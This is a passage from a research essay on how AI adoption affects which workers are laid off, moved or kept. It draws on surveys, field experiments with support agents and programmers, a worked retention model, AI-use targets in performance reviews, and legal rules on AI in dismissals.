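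Gallup compared 660 people who were out of work because of a layoff with people who had jobs. Only about seven of the 660 blamed AI, so the comparison describes layoffs of all kinds during a period when AI was spreading.

| | Laid off | Employed |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI once a year or less | 62% | 50% |
| Used AI at least a few times a week | 22% | 28% |
| Worked fully remotely | 25% | 13% |
| Worked in the technology industry | 13% | 6% |
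| Managers | 11% | 9% |
| Technical or professional jobs | 37% | 37% |

Based on these shares, the odds of being in the laid-off group were about 1.6 times as high for people who hardly ever used AI as for everyone else, and a little over twice as high for fully remote workers. The difference for managers could be due to chance, so the survey provides no clear evidence that employers cut management more heavily than other levels.

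The gap was widest in the technology industry. Gallup estimated that 18% of technology workers who used AI less than once a month had been laid off, compared with 6% of those who used it more often (The Spokesman-Review, *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*). If 13% of the 660 laid-off people came from technology, this comparison depends on fewer than 90 of them.

James and Pendell report that the general link between AI use and layoffs remained after adjusting for age, education, industry and the time since the layoff. The simplest explanation is that AI users produced more and their employers kept them. But a coming layoff could also reduce AI use, because someone whose project is ending, or who expects to be let go, has little reason to learn a new tool. Laid-off people were also describing a job they had left, often months earlier, when fewer people used AI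 at work. Adjusting for the time since the layoff should remove some of that difference, but perhaps not all.

The kind of job may matter more. At a technology company, programmers use AI far more than recruiters, receptionists and event staff do. If the company cuts its recruiting team because it has stopped hiring, the survey would show non-users losing their jobs even if the company never considered who used AI. Gallup adjusted for industry but apparently not for occupation within it, and James and Pendell acknowledge that the gap may reflect differences in role or skill.

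Gallup did not have performance ratings or data on workplace ties either. Strong performers might adopt AI early and also be safer from layoffs because of their performance, and well-connected workers might hear about useful tools from colleagues sooner. Some employers now count AI use in performance reviews, so using AI could itself help workers keep their jobs, but the survey can't distinguish this from the other explanations.

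The figures on remote workers may show that people are easier to lay off when decision-makers rarely see them, but they could also reflect heavier job cuts at technology companies, which have many remote staff. Hybrid workers made up about the same share of the laid-off as of the employed (28% and 26%), so any disadvantage seems limited to fully remote workers.

Both comparisons also leave out laid-off people who quickly found new jobs, because Gallup surveyed people who were still out of work. Fully remote jobs are scarce, so people who want another one may search for longer, and people who use AI may find work faster. These differences in search time would raise the shares of fully remote workers and non-users in the laid-off group even if employers had laid off everyone at the same rate.

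### Cuts where AI wasn't paying off

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 350 executives at firms with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Among firms that were testing or using what Gartner calls autonomous business capabilities, such as AI agents, about 80% reported reducing their workforce. The rate was nearly the same whether executives reported high returns from the technology or modest and even negative ones. If employers were laying people off because AI had taken over their work, cuts should be more common at firms where AI works well.

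The 80% figure does not show that AI caused the cuts. Large companies cut jobs for many reasons, and the survey has no comparison group of similar firms that weren't using AI, so it can't show how many would have cut jobs anyway. The survey also dates from the third quarter of 2025. In the international survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which covered a much wider range of firms, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment.

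The equal rates are more informative, but they show only how many firms cut jobs, and successful adopters may have each cut more jobs. Helen Poitevin, who worked on the survey, told Fortune that the cuts looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts" (Angelo, 2026, *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*). That sounds more like firms cutting in the hope of savings than firms whose software had already made people unnecessary. Under the retention condition, a manager who expects AI to reduce what a worker adds has the same reason to cut the job as one who has seen it happen, but the expectation may be wrong.

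Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for layoffs it wanted to make for other reasons. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", though he added that AI was also displacing some workers. Altman sells AI, so he has an interest in it not being blamed. But Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data company Lightcast who has no such obvious interest, told Human Resources Director (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026) that the labour data did not show mass replacement of workers by AI.

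Companies have a motive to attribute layoffs to AI. Investors reward firms that turn towards it. In an extreme example from CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs*, shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced such a change. Reorganising around AI is also a more flattering explanation than falling sales or too much hiring. Two decades ago, Hallock's senior managers already thought that firms put some spin on the reasons they gave for layoffs.

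Companies can also cut jobs because of AI without using it to do the work. Angelo reports that Microsoft and Meta said they needed to cut staff to free up cash while spending heavily on AI infrastructure. It would be unfair to call AI a pretext in those cases, because the spending is real, but the savings are small next to the investment if Cappelli's calculation for managers is any guide. Workers laid off to help pay for data centres may have been doing their jobs well.

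The evidence suggests that the layoffs employers attribute to AI include jobs it has already replaced, jobs employers plan to replace with it, budget cuts, and some cases where AI is an excuse. The share of each is unknown. Where AI is only the stated reason, employers still have to choose whom to lay off in the usual way, and ratings, tenure and connections probably all matter.

### Which jobs the companies cut

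Salesforce, which sells business software, is the clearest large case of a company cutting workers because of the role they held. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in an August 2025 podcast interview, reported by CIO Dive, that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 people to roughly 5,000 after AI agents started talking to customers.

Benioff's totals don't show how the company chose which 4,000 jobs to remove, or how many of them it removed through layoffs rather than by moving people or not replacing those who left. But the size of a cut affects how many underperformers lose their jobs. As an illustration, if the company had laid off the 4,000 people with the lowest ratings, and ratings had the 0.5 correlation with true performance used earlier, about 80% of the weakest tenth of staff would have lost their jobs, along with about 13% of the best tenth. If a firm cut only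 a tenth of its staff on the same basis, about 32% of the weakest tenth would go, because rating errors would keep many weak workers out of the lowest-rated tenth.

Salesforce also seems to have gone further than most companies. In another survey, Gartner (2026) found that 31% of 321 customer service leaders had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff by early 2027, while 85% were giving their human agents wider responsibilities.

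Procter & Gamble's plan also targets a function, product supply, but spreads the reduction over about four years. The company needs to shrink that workforce by 5% to 9% a year to reach its target. If that many people retire or quit, it could do this mostly by not replacing them, which is how firms that adopt AI have tended to shrink so far. A weak performer in product supply would then be safer than one in a department facing the same cut in a single month, and applicants would bear more of the loss.

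Visa's 7% target for the size of its cut doesn't show whether the company chose people by role, management level, rating or AI use. Angelo's descriptions of the Microsoft and Meta cuts don't show this either. A need for cash explains why a company wants a smaller payroll, but not whom it lays off, since many different layoff lists would save the same amount.

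## When AI raises output, are weak performers dismissed, moved or left where they are?

No study seems to have sorted workers by their performance before AI arrived and then recorded whom the employer dismissed, moved or kept. Companies that blame AI for layoffs rarely explain how they chose whom to lay off. Any answer must therefore be inferred, mainly from studies of which workers' output AI raises and from older evidence on how employers make these choices.

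*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) comes closest to a direct answer. It compares how many customer support agents left, grouped by their earlier performance. Agents with an AI assistant were less likely to leave than agents of the same tenure without one. This held for both weak and strong agents, with no clear difference between them. If the firm had been using AI to remove weak agents, we would expect more of them to leave. But the figures don't separate quits from dismissals, and the researchers warn that the firm may have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

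### Whose output AI raises

The 5,172 agents in that study, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat for a Fortune 500 software company. Starting in late 2020, the company gave about 1,600 of them a tool that suggested replies. It could train only a few people at a time, so agents on the same team started in different months. The researchers compared each agent's progress with that of colleagues who didn't yet have the tool.

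The tool raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by an average of 15%. The researchers scored agents over three months on their speed, the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction. The weakest fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, an increase of about half a problem, which implies a rise from about 1.4 to 1.9. The average for all agents before the tool arrived was 2.0. The strongest fifth showed no clear change in that rate, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

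The tool's maker trained it with extra weight on the best agents' chats, so weak agents were probably getting some of their stronger colleagues' methods. The researchers also checked whether weak agents would have improved without the tool, since people often do better after a few bad months, and found no strong sign of this.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found much the same at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen support agents. Agents with the lowest customer ratings before the experiment improved most. The top fifth got lower ratings than before, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. These agents often handle several chats at once, and the tool seems to have led the best of them to keep each customer waiting longer.

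Across all agents, however, the share of customers who came back for more help did not clearly fall. The assistant made chats quicker and customers happier without clearly solving more of their problems, so an employer who relies on customer ratings may overestimate how much a weak agent has improved.

The evidence on programmers is more mixed. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) followed 187,489 open-source programmers. GitHub gave Copilot free to those whose projects ranked high enough on an internal list, and the researchers compared people just above the cut-off with people just below it. Among those who qualified, coding's share of activity was 5.4 percentage points higher, and the share spent on project management, such as dealing with other people's requests, was 10 points lower. Both differences were larger among programmers the researchers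 classed as less able.

According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Frank Nagle, one of the researchers, concluded that cutting entry-level jobs is a "profound strategic error" because those workers are likely to get the best results from AI. The study doesn't show that, because it measures how people divided their activity and has no data on how good their code was. The researchers also judged ability by proxies such as a programmer's followers and years on GitHub, and even the "less able" group worked on projects important enough for GitHub to rank.

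Other researchers have found that stronger or more experienced people gain more from AI. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million code contributions by about 160,000 programmers. They estimate that AI raised the number of contributions by 3.6%, and that the gain came entirely from experienced programmers. Less experienced programmers used AI in more of their code (37%, against 27% for experienced ones) but hardly benefited, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

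*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) summarises a field experiment in which Otis and co-authors tested an AI business assistant with Kenyan entrepreneurs. The assistant had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost.

Inexperience is a poor measure of weak performance, because a novice may become very good. The programming studies also disagree about whether less experienced programmers gain more from AI. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites field experiments by Cui and co-authors in which AI raised programmers' output by 26% on average, and by more for those with short tenure. Experiments isolate the tool's effect better than the method of Daniotti and colleagues, who had to infer AI use from the code itself but observed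 far more ordinary work.

The results may differ partly because the tasks differ, though this is a guess. A support agent with a common software problem needs an answer that the company already has, and a tool can supply it to a weak worker who doesn't know it. A shopkeeper asking how to increase sales gets plausible suggestions, some of them bad, and gains little without the judgement to choose among them.

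In an experiment reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), participants taught themselves a technical subject, some with a language model and some with ordinary materials. The model helped on average, but people who were poor at questioning it and checking its answers gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor earlier knowledge predicted who would gain. If that holds in offices, a low performance rating from before AI adoption is a poor guide to how much AI will improve someone's work.

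The tools are also changing. Microsoft introduced coding agents in early 2026. Engineers one grade above mid-level had about 22% higher odds of trying one than mid-level engineers, and junior engineers had 13% to 14% lower odds, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). One developer there thought the tools suited people who can break work into pieces and then check the result. Engineers who try a tool don't necessarily produce more with it. But if coding agents are most useful to people who can plan and check work, the pattern among support agents in 2020 and 2021 may not last.

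### The retention condition with AI added

The retention condition compares the total value of keeping a worker with the wage. In an invented example, workers A and B each earn 100 a year. A's measured output (v) is 80, and A also helps colleagues in ways worth 10 (s). Dismissing A would cost the firm 5 a year (f), and the manager would give up 10 a year to avoid doing it (m). B is faster and has no particular friends, with v at 120, s at 0, f at 5 and m at 0. The owner's total leaves out m.

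| | A, to the owner | B, to the owner | A, to the manager | B, to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 95 | 125 | 105 | 125 |
| AI adds 30 to A's output and 5 to B's | 125 | 130 | 135 | 130 |
| AI adds 5 to A's output and 30 to B's | 100 | 155 | 110 | 155 |
| AI adds 30 to A's output and takes 5 from B's | 125 | 120 | 135 | 120 |
| AI can supply either worker's output for 30 | 45 | 35 | 55 | 35 |

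Before AI, A has a job only because the manager doesn't want to fire A. If there is room for only one of the two, the manager keeps B, because the gap of 30 between them outweighs the manager's friendship with A.

The second row resembles what happened to the support agents. A's output now covers the wage without the manager's help, so both workers stay if there is work for both. If one has to go, the owner would still dismiss A, but AI has improved A's work and cut the gap between the two from 30 to 5. The manager's reluctance to dismiss A is worth 10, so A's friendship with the manager is now enough to save A's job, and B is dismissed instead.

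*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes such changes using an employer's quality threshold. AI "upgrades" a worker it moves above the threshold and "downgrades" one it moves below. In the owner's view, AI upgrades A. In the fourth row, which resembles Alibaba's results, B gets worse but is not downgraded, because B stays well above the threshold. Even the owner, however, would now rather keep A.

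In the last row, the firm would pay no more than 30 for either worker's output, so neither covers the wage and both jobs are in danger. But if one post remains, perhaps to handle what the software gets wrong, A is worth more to the owner than B, because B's only advantage was speed at work that has become cheap, and the firm can't buy A's help to colleagues from an AI supplier.

Several changes would reverse these results. The third row shows the simplest, in which AI helps the stronger worker more. The owner would then find A barely worth keeping, and would choose B by a wide margin if there were room for only one worker.

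AI may also improve A's possible replacements. Support agents with two months' experience and the AI assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Suppose that before AI a recruit would have been worth exactly the wage, after hiring costs, and that AI also adds 30 to a recruit's output. A current worker now has to be worth 130 to keep the job. The owner would replace A, who is worth 125, and B would only just keep the job.

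The result in the last row also changes easily. If an AI system can answer the questions that colleagues bring to A, s falls to zero and A is worth 35, the same as B. A and B also tie if the AI supplier charges by the amount produced, because replacing A's smaller output would then cost only 20.

The extra output may also be worth less than it looks. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large AI gains on coding tasks only partly carried over to released software, because people still had to do the other steps. If only a third of A's extra 30 reaches customers, A is worth 105 to the owner. That still covers the wage, but the gap between A and B is again more than 20.

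### Left where they are

AI can speed up work without raising a weak worker's measured output. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Less experienced workers saved more. But people who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008), and Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gain as spare time at work.

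For a worker like A, nothing would then change. The records would still show 80, and the job would still depend on the manager.

The survey has some weak points. The share of the working day that users spent on leisure rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which seems to be less than half of the time they saved, so some of it must have gone elsewhere. A surprising 36% of users said their output had fallen. About 40% of those said they weren't yet used to the tools, and some may have misread the question, which asked for current output on a scale where 100 was output before AI. Such errors would push the correlation towards zero even if people who saved time did produce more.

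Suh and Oh asked workers, and the answers don't show whether employers knew about the spare time. Workers have a reason to keep quiet about it. Managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical support agent's pay, and that firms commonly raise the targets when too many agents reach them. An agent who shows the full gain from AI may therefore earn more for a few months, then need the higher output to earn what they did before. A raised target could also make a weak agent who had reached the old one an underperformer again.

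Keeping quiet is also risky. If B's output rises and A's stays at 80 because A is resting, A looks worse by comparison. An employer who discovers that a job now takes fewer hours may also decide it needs fewer people.

Some workers may gain nothing from AI because the fear of losing their job puts them off using it. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, describes research on millions of employees' Glassdoor reviews. Comments about AI were much more negative than reviews in general, and those about job security were the most critical. The tone became sharply worse after a company announced layoffs because of AI. Firms whose staff felt better about AI were also more productive.

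Ma takes this as a sign that many employees are resisting AI. But the reviews record attitudes, and someone can dislike a tool and use it every day. People who post reviews may also be unhappier than their colleagues, and working at a productive company could make employees feel better about AI.

If Ma is right, weak performers may be the worst affected. They have the most to gain from a tool like the support agents' assistant, and probably the most reason to fear being replaced. A weak worker who avoids AI out of fear stays at 80 while the others move up. Gallup's finding that laid-off people had used AI less than people still in work fits this account, but it also fits several others.

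An employer may also limit workers' use of AI. Aseri, whose research Maryland Smith (2026) describes, argues that star performers lose motivation when AI lets everyone else catch up, and that the loss can outweigh the gain. He advises using AI only partly, so that it helps a struggling employee without making that person better than the star. A firm that followed this advice would deliberately give up some of A's improvement. The best support agents did do slightly worse work with AI, but the tool may have distracted them rather than reduced their motivation.

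### Moved to other work

One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that some contact centres were already asking their high-skill agents to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. This is a single remark, but it makes sense because the task requires knowing what a good answer is. AI may therefore create jobs inside a firm that workers at risk of losing their own can't fill.

The outcome could be different if workers can move to another department. Suppose AI takes over what A and B do, and a nearby department has a vacancy that pays 100. Either of them would produce 90 there after retraining that costs the equivalent of 5 a year. Moving a worker also saves the firm the 5 that a dismissal would cost. If A's knowledge of the firm is still worth 10 to the new colleagues, moving A brings the firm 90 + 10 + 5 − 5 = 100, which covers the pay, so A gets the post. Moving B would bring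 only 90, and hiring an outsider who would produce 100 but cost 5 a year to recruit would bring 95, so neither gets it. If A's knowledge is useful only in the old department, nobody gets the post.

It is harder to say whether retraining works for weak performers. The support agents provide some evidence, because their tool occasionally broke down. During outages, agents who had used it for a few months still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived, while agents who had used it for one month were not much faster. The agents who kept the benefit were those who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. The estimates are noisy because outages were rare. They suggest that people can learn from AI how to do their present job better, but they don't show that anyone learned a different job.

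Anand and Idan found that giving learners conceptual maps of the subject narrowed the gap in their results. Structured training may therefore help the people who get least out of AI without training, although the participants were only stand-ins for early-career office workers.

A manager whose bonus depends on the team's results has a reason to keep B and recommend A to another department, which also avoids having to dismiss A. The manager there has the opposite interest and will probably look at A's ratings. Friends may matter a good deal here, because someone in the other department can tell A about the vacancy early and explain what the ratings leave out, much as colleagues spoke up for people in the layoff meetings that Wu's interviewees described. B has only a record in a skill the firm no longer needs. All of this is inference, and the Copilot study found no clear change in the number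 of posts that firms filled internally.

Under Germany's Protection Against Dismissal Act, an employer can't dismiss someone for operational reasons if the company has another vacant job that the person could do, including after reasonable retraining. German courts generally don't judge whether the business decision behind a dismissal was wise, so a worker replaced by software would gain little by arguing that the firm should have kept people. The worker would have a better chance arguing that the work still exists, that the employer overlooked a vacancy, or that it picked the wrong person among comparable staff. American employers have no general duty to offer other work, though a union contract can create one.

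In *Elevate Before You Eliminate*, He, Zhou and colleagues argue that firms everywhere should redesign jobs before laying anyone off because of AI. They propose a rebuttable presumption against such layoffs, so that a layoff would count as unjustified unless the employer showed otherwise. They mainly object to managers concluding that a worker is surplus because AI can do many of the job's tasks. The researchers work at Alibaba and a laboratory it runs with a university in Singapore, and they offer no evidence on how redeployed workers fare.

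### Laid off

An employer has the most reason to lay people off when it can't sell the extra output from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the software company could have handled the same number of customer problems with about 12% fewer hours of work. It might not need layoffs to do so. By industry estimates, 60% of contact centre agents leave each year, so a centre could shrink by 12% in about two and a half months by not replacing them. That would take longer if AI also makes agents less likely to leave, as it seems to have done at this company. Demand may also grow, since customers who now avoid the help line because of long waits might start using it.

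Some evidence suggests that demand for software doesn't keep up with output. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in the number of new apps but no increase in overall app use.

Fixed demand can change which workers are worth keeping. Suppose a team has five workers like A and five like B, and customers will buy only the 1,000 of output it produced before AI. AI adds 30 to each A's output and 5 to each B's, so the team can now produce 1,175. It could produce 1,050 without one B or 1,065 without one A, so nine people are enough either way, and the extra 15 from cutting an A would go unsold. Since each A also helps colleagues, the owner loses less by cutting a B. An employer who ranks people only by individual output would still cut an A.

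If AI narrows the performance gap between workers, an employer that lays people off by rating may miss more of its weakest staff. In the earlier example, laying off the lowest-rated tenth removed about 32% of the weakest tenth. Suppose AI halves the differences in true performance while the ratings stay as noisy as before. The correlation between ratings and true performance then falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the same layoff removes only about 21% of the weakest tenth, compared with 10% if names were chosen at random. More of the layoffs therefore fall on stronger workers.

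None of this helps when the firm closes a whole unit. If AI can do the unit's work at a small fraction of the cost, as in the last row of the table, A's improvement and B's speed don't matter, and A and B both need another post.

Workers dismissed this way may find other jobs. In the main version of Fofanah's simulation, 94% of dismissed workers found work again at some point, and 17.6 of the 21.5 dismissed in a typical run had a job at the end. Dismissals still left more people without work overall, because dismissed workers again competed with AI systems for openings. Someone who leaves with a poor record would probably find the search harder than the simulated workers did, though many of the teachers Chicago's principals dropped soon found another post.

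## What does AI change about how managers judge staff and how colleagues connect?

Employers can decide whom to keep using only what their managers know about each worker, and AI can make that both easier and harder to learn. *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes software that brings together survey comments, chats and records of employees' behaviour in one view. But anyone with a chatbot can now produce a competent-looking report. Managers in Singapore are finding it difficult to see whose thinking is behind the work they review, according to AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026). The article cites a survey commissioned by monday.com, which sells software for organising work and so has an interest in the problem.

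The accuracy of the records affects how much a worker's ties count, even if the manager is entirely fair. Let r be the correlation between a worker's recorded and true output. A sensible manager who already has an expectation of the worker, and then sees the record, would estimate

output = r² × record + (1 − r²) × expectation

Suppose two clerks both have a record of 80, but the manager expects 95 from the one colleagues speak well of and 75 from the other, whom nobody mentions. If r is 0.5, the figure used earlier for ratings, the manager's estimates are about 91 and 76, a gap of 15. If better records raise r to 0.7, the gap narrows to 10. If AI makes it so hard to tell whose work is whose that r falls to 0.3, the gap widens to 18. A good reputation therefore helps more when records are less reliable. The formula assumes that the manager knows how unreliable the records are, which many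 managers probably don't.

### What restaurants did with better records

Better records don't necessarily lead to dismissals. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 American restaurants from five chains that installed software to detect theft by waiters. A common trick is to cancel a sale on the computer and pocket the customer's cash. The software sent managers a weekly report naming the people responsible for the most blatant cases. The vendor installed it at different restaurants at different times, for reasons unrelated to how much their staff stole, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had the software with those still waiting.

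Detected theft fell by 22%, or only $24 a week per restaurant, but weekly revenue rose by $2,975, about 7%. Some of that increase may reflect a drop in theft that the software had never detected. The researchers think much of it came from waiters who could no longer steal and so sold more to earn tips. Sales of drinks, which have high profit margins, rose by about 10.5%, and the average tip rose by 0.3 percentage points.

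When Pierce and colleagues followed the same waiters over time, theft per hour fell as much as it did for the staff as a whole, so most of the improvement came from individuals changing their behaviour rather than from honest waiters replacing dishonest ones. People with a record of theft did leave more often, but rarely within two weeks of a report naming them. This suggests that they quit because the job now paid less, though a manager could also take longer than two weeks to push someone out. Managers did seem to use the information in a milder way than firing people, because the other waiters' hours rose by 2.25 a week while the known thieves' hours stayed the same.

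Managers therefore had good evidence against particular people but seldom seem to have fired them, much as the manager of the fruit farm kept slow pickers until he had a bonus to lose. The improvement may not carry over to salaried office staff, who can't earn more tips by working harder when monitored. The software also recorded behavior that managers clearly wanted less of, whereas most of the records that AI tools generate show activity, which can be high or low in a good worker.

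### AI use as a measure of performance

Some employers now count AI use when they judge staff. Meta's head of human resources told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a focus of reviews in 2026, according to *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. One Meta employee then built a leaderboard that ranked the company's 85,000 staff by how many tokens (the small chunks of text that an AI model reads and writes) they had used. The top user used about 281 billion in 30 days, which would have cost around $1.4 million at list prices. The leaderboard closed two days after news of it got out. Neither Mark Zuckerberg nor the technology chief who had urged staff to spend without limit was in the top 250.

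Amazon had its own leaderboard, and Huxiu reports that employees climbed it by giving the AI pointless tasks. Amazon shut it down. It then revised its guideline for software engineers, as Tilo describes in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026). Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, grades employees on AI but gives them no credit for saving time, as Stoller reports in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (2026). That rule makes some sense if workers take the saved time as a break, as Suh and Oh's Korean survey suggests many do.

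The case of a large Chinese medical-device company shows how far staff will go to reach a target. In March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 office, sales and research employees an AI assistant trained on its own documents, and only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. The company then required 200 queries a month from each employee. It warned employees the first time they fell short and fined them about 2% of monthly pay if they did so repeatedly. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) had the text and time of every query for their paper *When Less Is More*.

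The rule got people to try the assistant, and by the end of May about 55% of employees had used it at least once. But 31% of the queries were personal, irrelevant to work or exact repeats of the same employee's earlier ones, and these queries were concentrated towards the end of each month. Among employees who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Managers could tell from these counts who had followed the rule, but not who was using AI well.

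In July the company halved the target. Headquarters announced this in a vague memo, so some branches switched at once while others kept the old target until the end of the year. Gong and colleagues used the difference in timing to estimate the effect. The lower target cut monthly queries per employee by 29, or 30%, and about 90% of the lost queries were repeats or off-task. Useful queries did not clearly change. Among more than 500 sales staff, the only group with individual results, monthly sales rose by 7%.

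A 7% rise is surprisingly large, given that the change freed only about half an hour a month if a pointless query takes a minute. The end-of-month rush may have taken sales staff away from customers at a bad time. Alternatively, branches that passed on the news promptly may have been better run in other ways, though this is less likely because sales had followed similar trends in both groups of branches before the change.

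An underperformer can reach a target for AI use more easily than a sales target, so a use target could offer a little protection. It could also end the protection a manager gives a friend. If the manager's bonus depends on how many of the team meet the target, and the friend never opens the assistant, the manager loses money by keeping the friend, even if the friend works as well as before. In the retention condition, the manager's share of the loss has risen. But the friend can meet the target in an afternoon by typing in 200 trivial questions, so few people would probably lose their jobs over a target this easy to game.

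### AI in layoff decisions

A count of AI use also falls to zero when someone is away. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company over its plan to lay off 8,000 people, about a tenth of its staff, according to Ortutay and Olson (2026) in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*. They claim that Meta chose them using AI systems, keystroke and activity data, dashboards of token use and algorithm-assisted rankings. All 26 had taken protected leave, and they argue that people on medical or family leave can't accumulate such scores. One says a manager warned him that taking leave would get him selected for layoff.

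Meta says that the claims have no merit and that people, not AI, make these decisions. Both sides could be partly right, because a person can draw up a layoff list while looking at a dashboard. The lawsuit alone can't show that people on leave were more likely to lose their jobs, because everyone who joined it had been on leave.

Two surveys suggest that some managers consult AI about layoffs, though both come from companies in the résumé business. *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026), from ResumeTemplates.com, surveyed 1,000 American managers at companies with more than 500 employees. About 59% used AI to help decide layoffs, and 43% had at least occasionally let it make a layoff decision without human review. The title is misleading because the survey included only managers who already used AI for decisions about their staff.

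The 43% is also hard to believe. If only managers who use AI for layoffs could give that answer, it would mean that nearly three-quarters of them had let AI decide alone. But at large companies, department heads, human resources staff and lawyers usually argue over the layoff list, so few managers can lay anyone off without review. Some respondents may have meant that they put forward the names a chatbot suggested.

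There is no clear sign that the practice is growing. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, a 2025 survey of 1,342 managers, found that 66% of those who relied on AI for decisions about their staff used it for layoffs. A year later, the figure was slightly lower, at 59%. The law firm Proskauer began its discussion of the 2025 survey, "If a recent survey is to be believed".

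Among managers in the 2026 survey who used AI for layoffs, 80% had it consider performance and productivity scores, 57% attendance, 42% pay and 32% tenure. About 31% included sick days or medical leave and 14% included age, which risks a lawsuit. Using AI this way doesn't remove the influence of workplace ties. If a manager rates a friend too generously, the AI works from that rating, and the result may look more objective than it is.

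The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as "high-risk" if employers use them to decide on promotion or dismissal or to monitor and evaluate staff. Employers using such a system will have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs and tell workers about it beforehand. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The firm also notes that not every AI system in these fields counts as high-risk, so the duties may not cover every tool a manager consults.

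Older European rules already apply. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has restricted fully automated decisions with legal effects. German works councils have a say over software that can monitor employees' performance. German layoff law limits the use of such software, because an employer normally can't choose between comparable staff by performance. The United States has no comparable federal law on AI in dismissals, and the Meta employees rely on existing laws about medical leave, disability and pregnancy.

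### Email, meetings and questions

AI could also change how many ties people have, though the largest experiment found little change in how much colleagues dealt with one another. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms from September 2023 to October 2024. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and video meetings (not GitHub's Copilot for programmers). Several of the researchers work for Microsoft.

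Before the experiment, the workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, and by 3.6 hours for people who used it in at least half the weeks. But they replied to about as many email conversations as before, roughly 14 a week, and just as quickly. Time in meetings stayed at a little over five hours. People with access finished slightly more co-written documents. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which covers 56 of the firms, found that meeting time fell significantly in as many firms as it rose.

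The typical worker in the experiment had only one close colleague with Copilot, and workers can't shorten meetings on their own. Even in the half of the sample with more such colleagues, an average of 37% of close colleagues had it. Dillon and colleagues therefore expect larger changes once whole organisations adapt. They also didn't see what the emails contained, so a reply drafted by Copilot counts the same as one written by a person, though it probably does less for a friendship.

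More than 90% of the software developers surveyed in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) also reported no change in how often they had meetings or how many work emails they wrote, whether or not they used AI often.

Programmers' behaviour on GitHub points the other way. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, reports that the open-source developers Hoffmann and colleagues followed had 79.3% fewer collaborators and worked on about 15 more projects after getting free access to GitHub Copilot. Hoffmann and colleagues describe this as a shift towards working alone. But open-source collaborators are often strangers who send in requests and corrections, so losing touch with them is different from losing touch with someone at the next desk.

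Asking for help is the contact between colleagues that an AI assistant can most easily replace. Ulfsnes, Moe and colleagues interviewed 13 people in software work for *Transforming Software Development with Generative AI* (2024) and found engineers asking AI instead of co-workers. Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It found that staff now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee sent Claude 80% to 90% of their questions. Another depended on their team 80% less but called the remaining 20% "crucial".

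These figures don't mean that conversations fell by 80%, because the first employee was also asking far more questions than before. For example, someone who asks three times as many questions and sends 85% of them to Claude still takes 45% as many to colleagues as before. About half of those interviewed said that their team hadn't changed how it worked together. The answers weren't anonymous, people with strong views were probably more likely to take part, and Anthropic warns that its findings probably don't apply to other workplaces. Much more capable models have come out since, and they can presumably answer more of the questions that employees still took to colleagues.

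In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 office workers to imagine doing various tasks with or without AI, then to say how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help. People said they would be less likely to ask after imagining work with AI, especially brainstorming. The drop was larger for ordinary staff than for managers. People were more willing to ask when they imagined using AI in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see it. The experiment isolates the effect of AI well, but it measures intentions in imagined situations.

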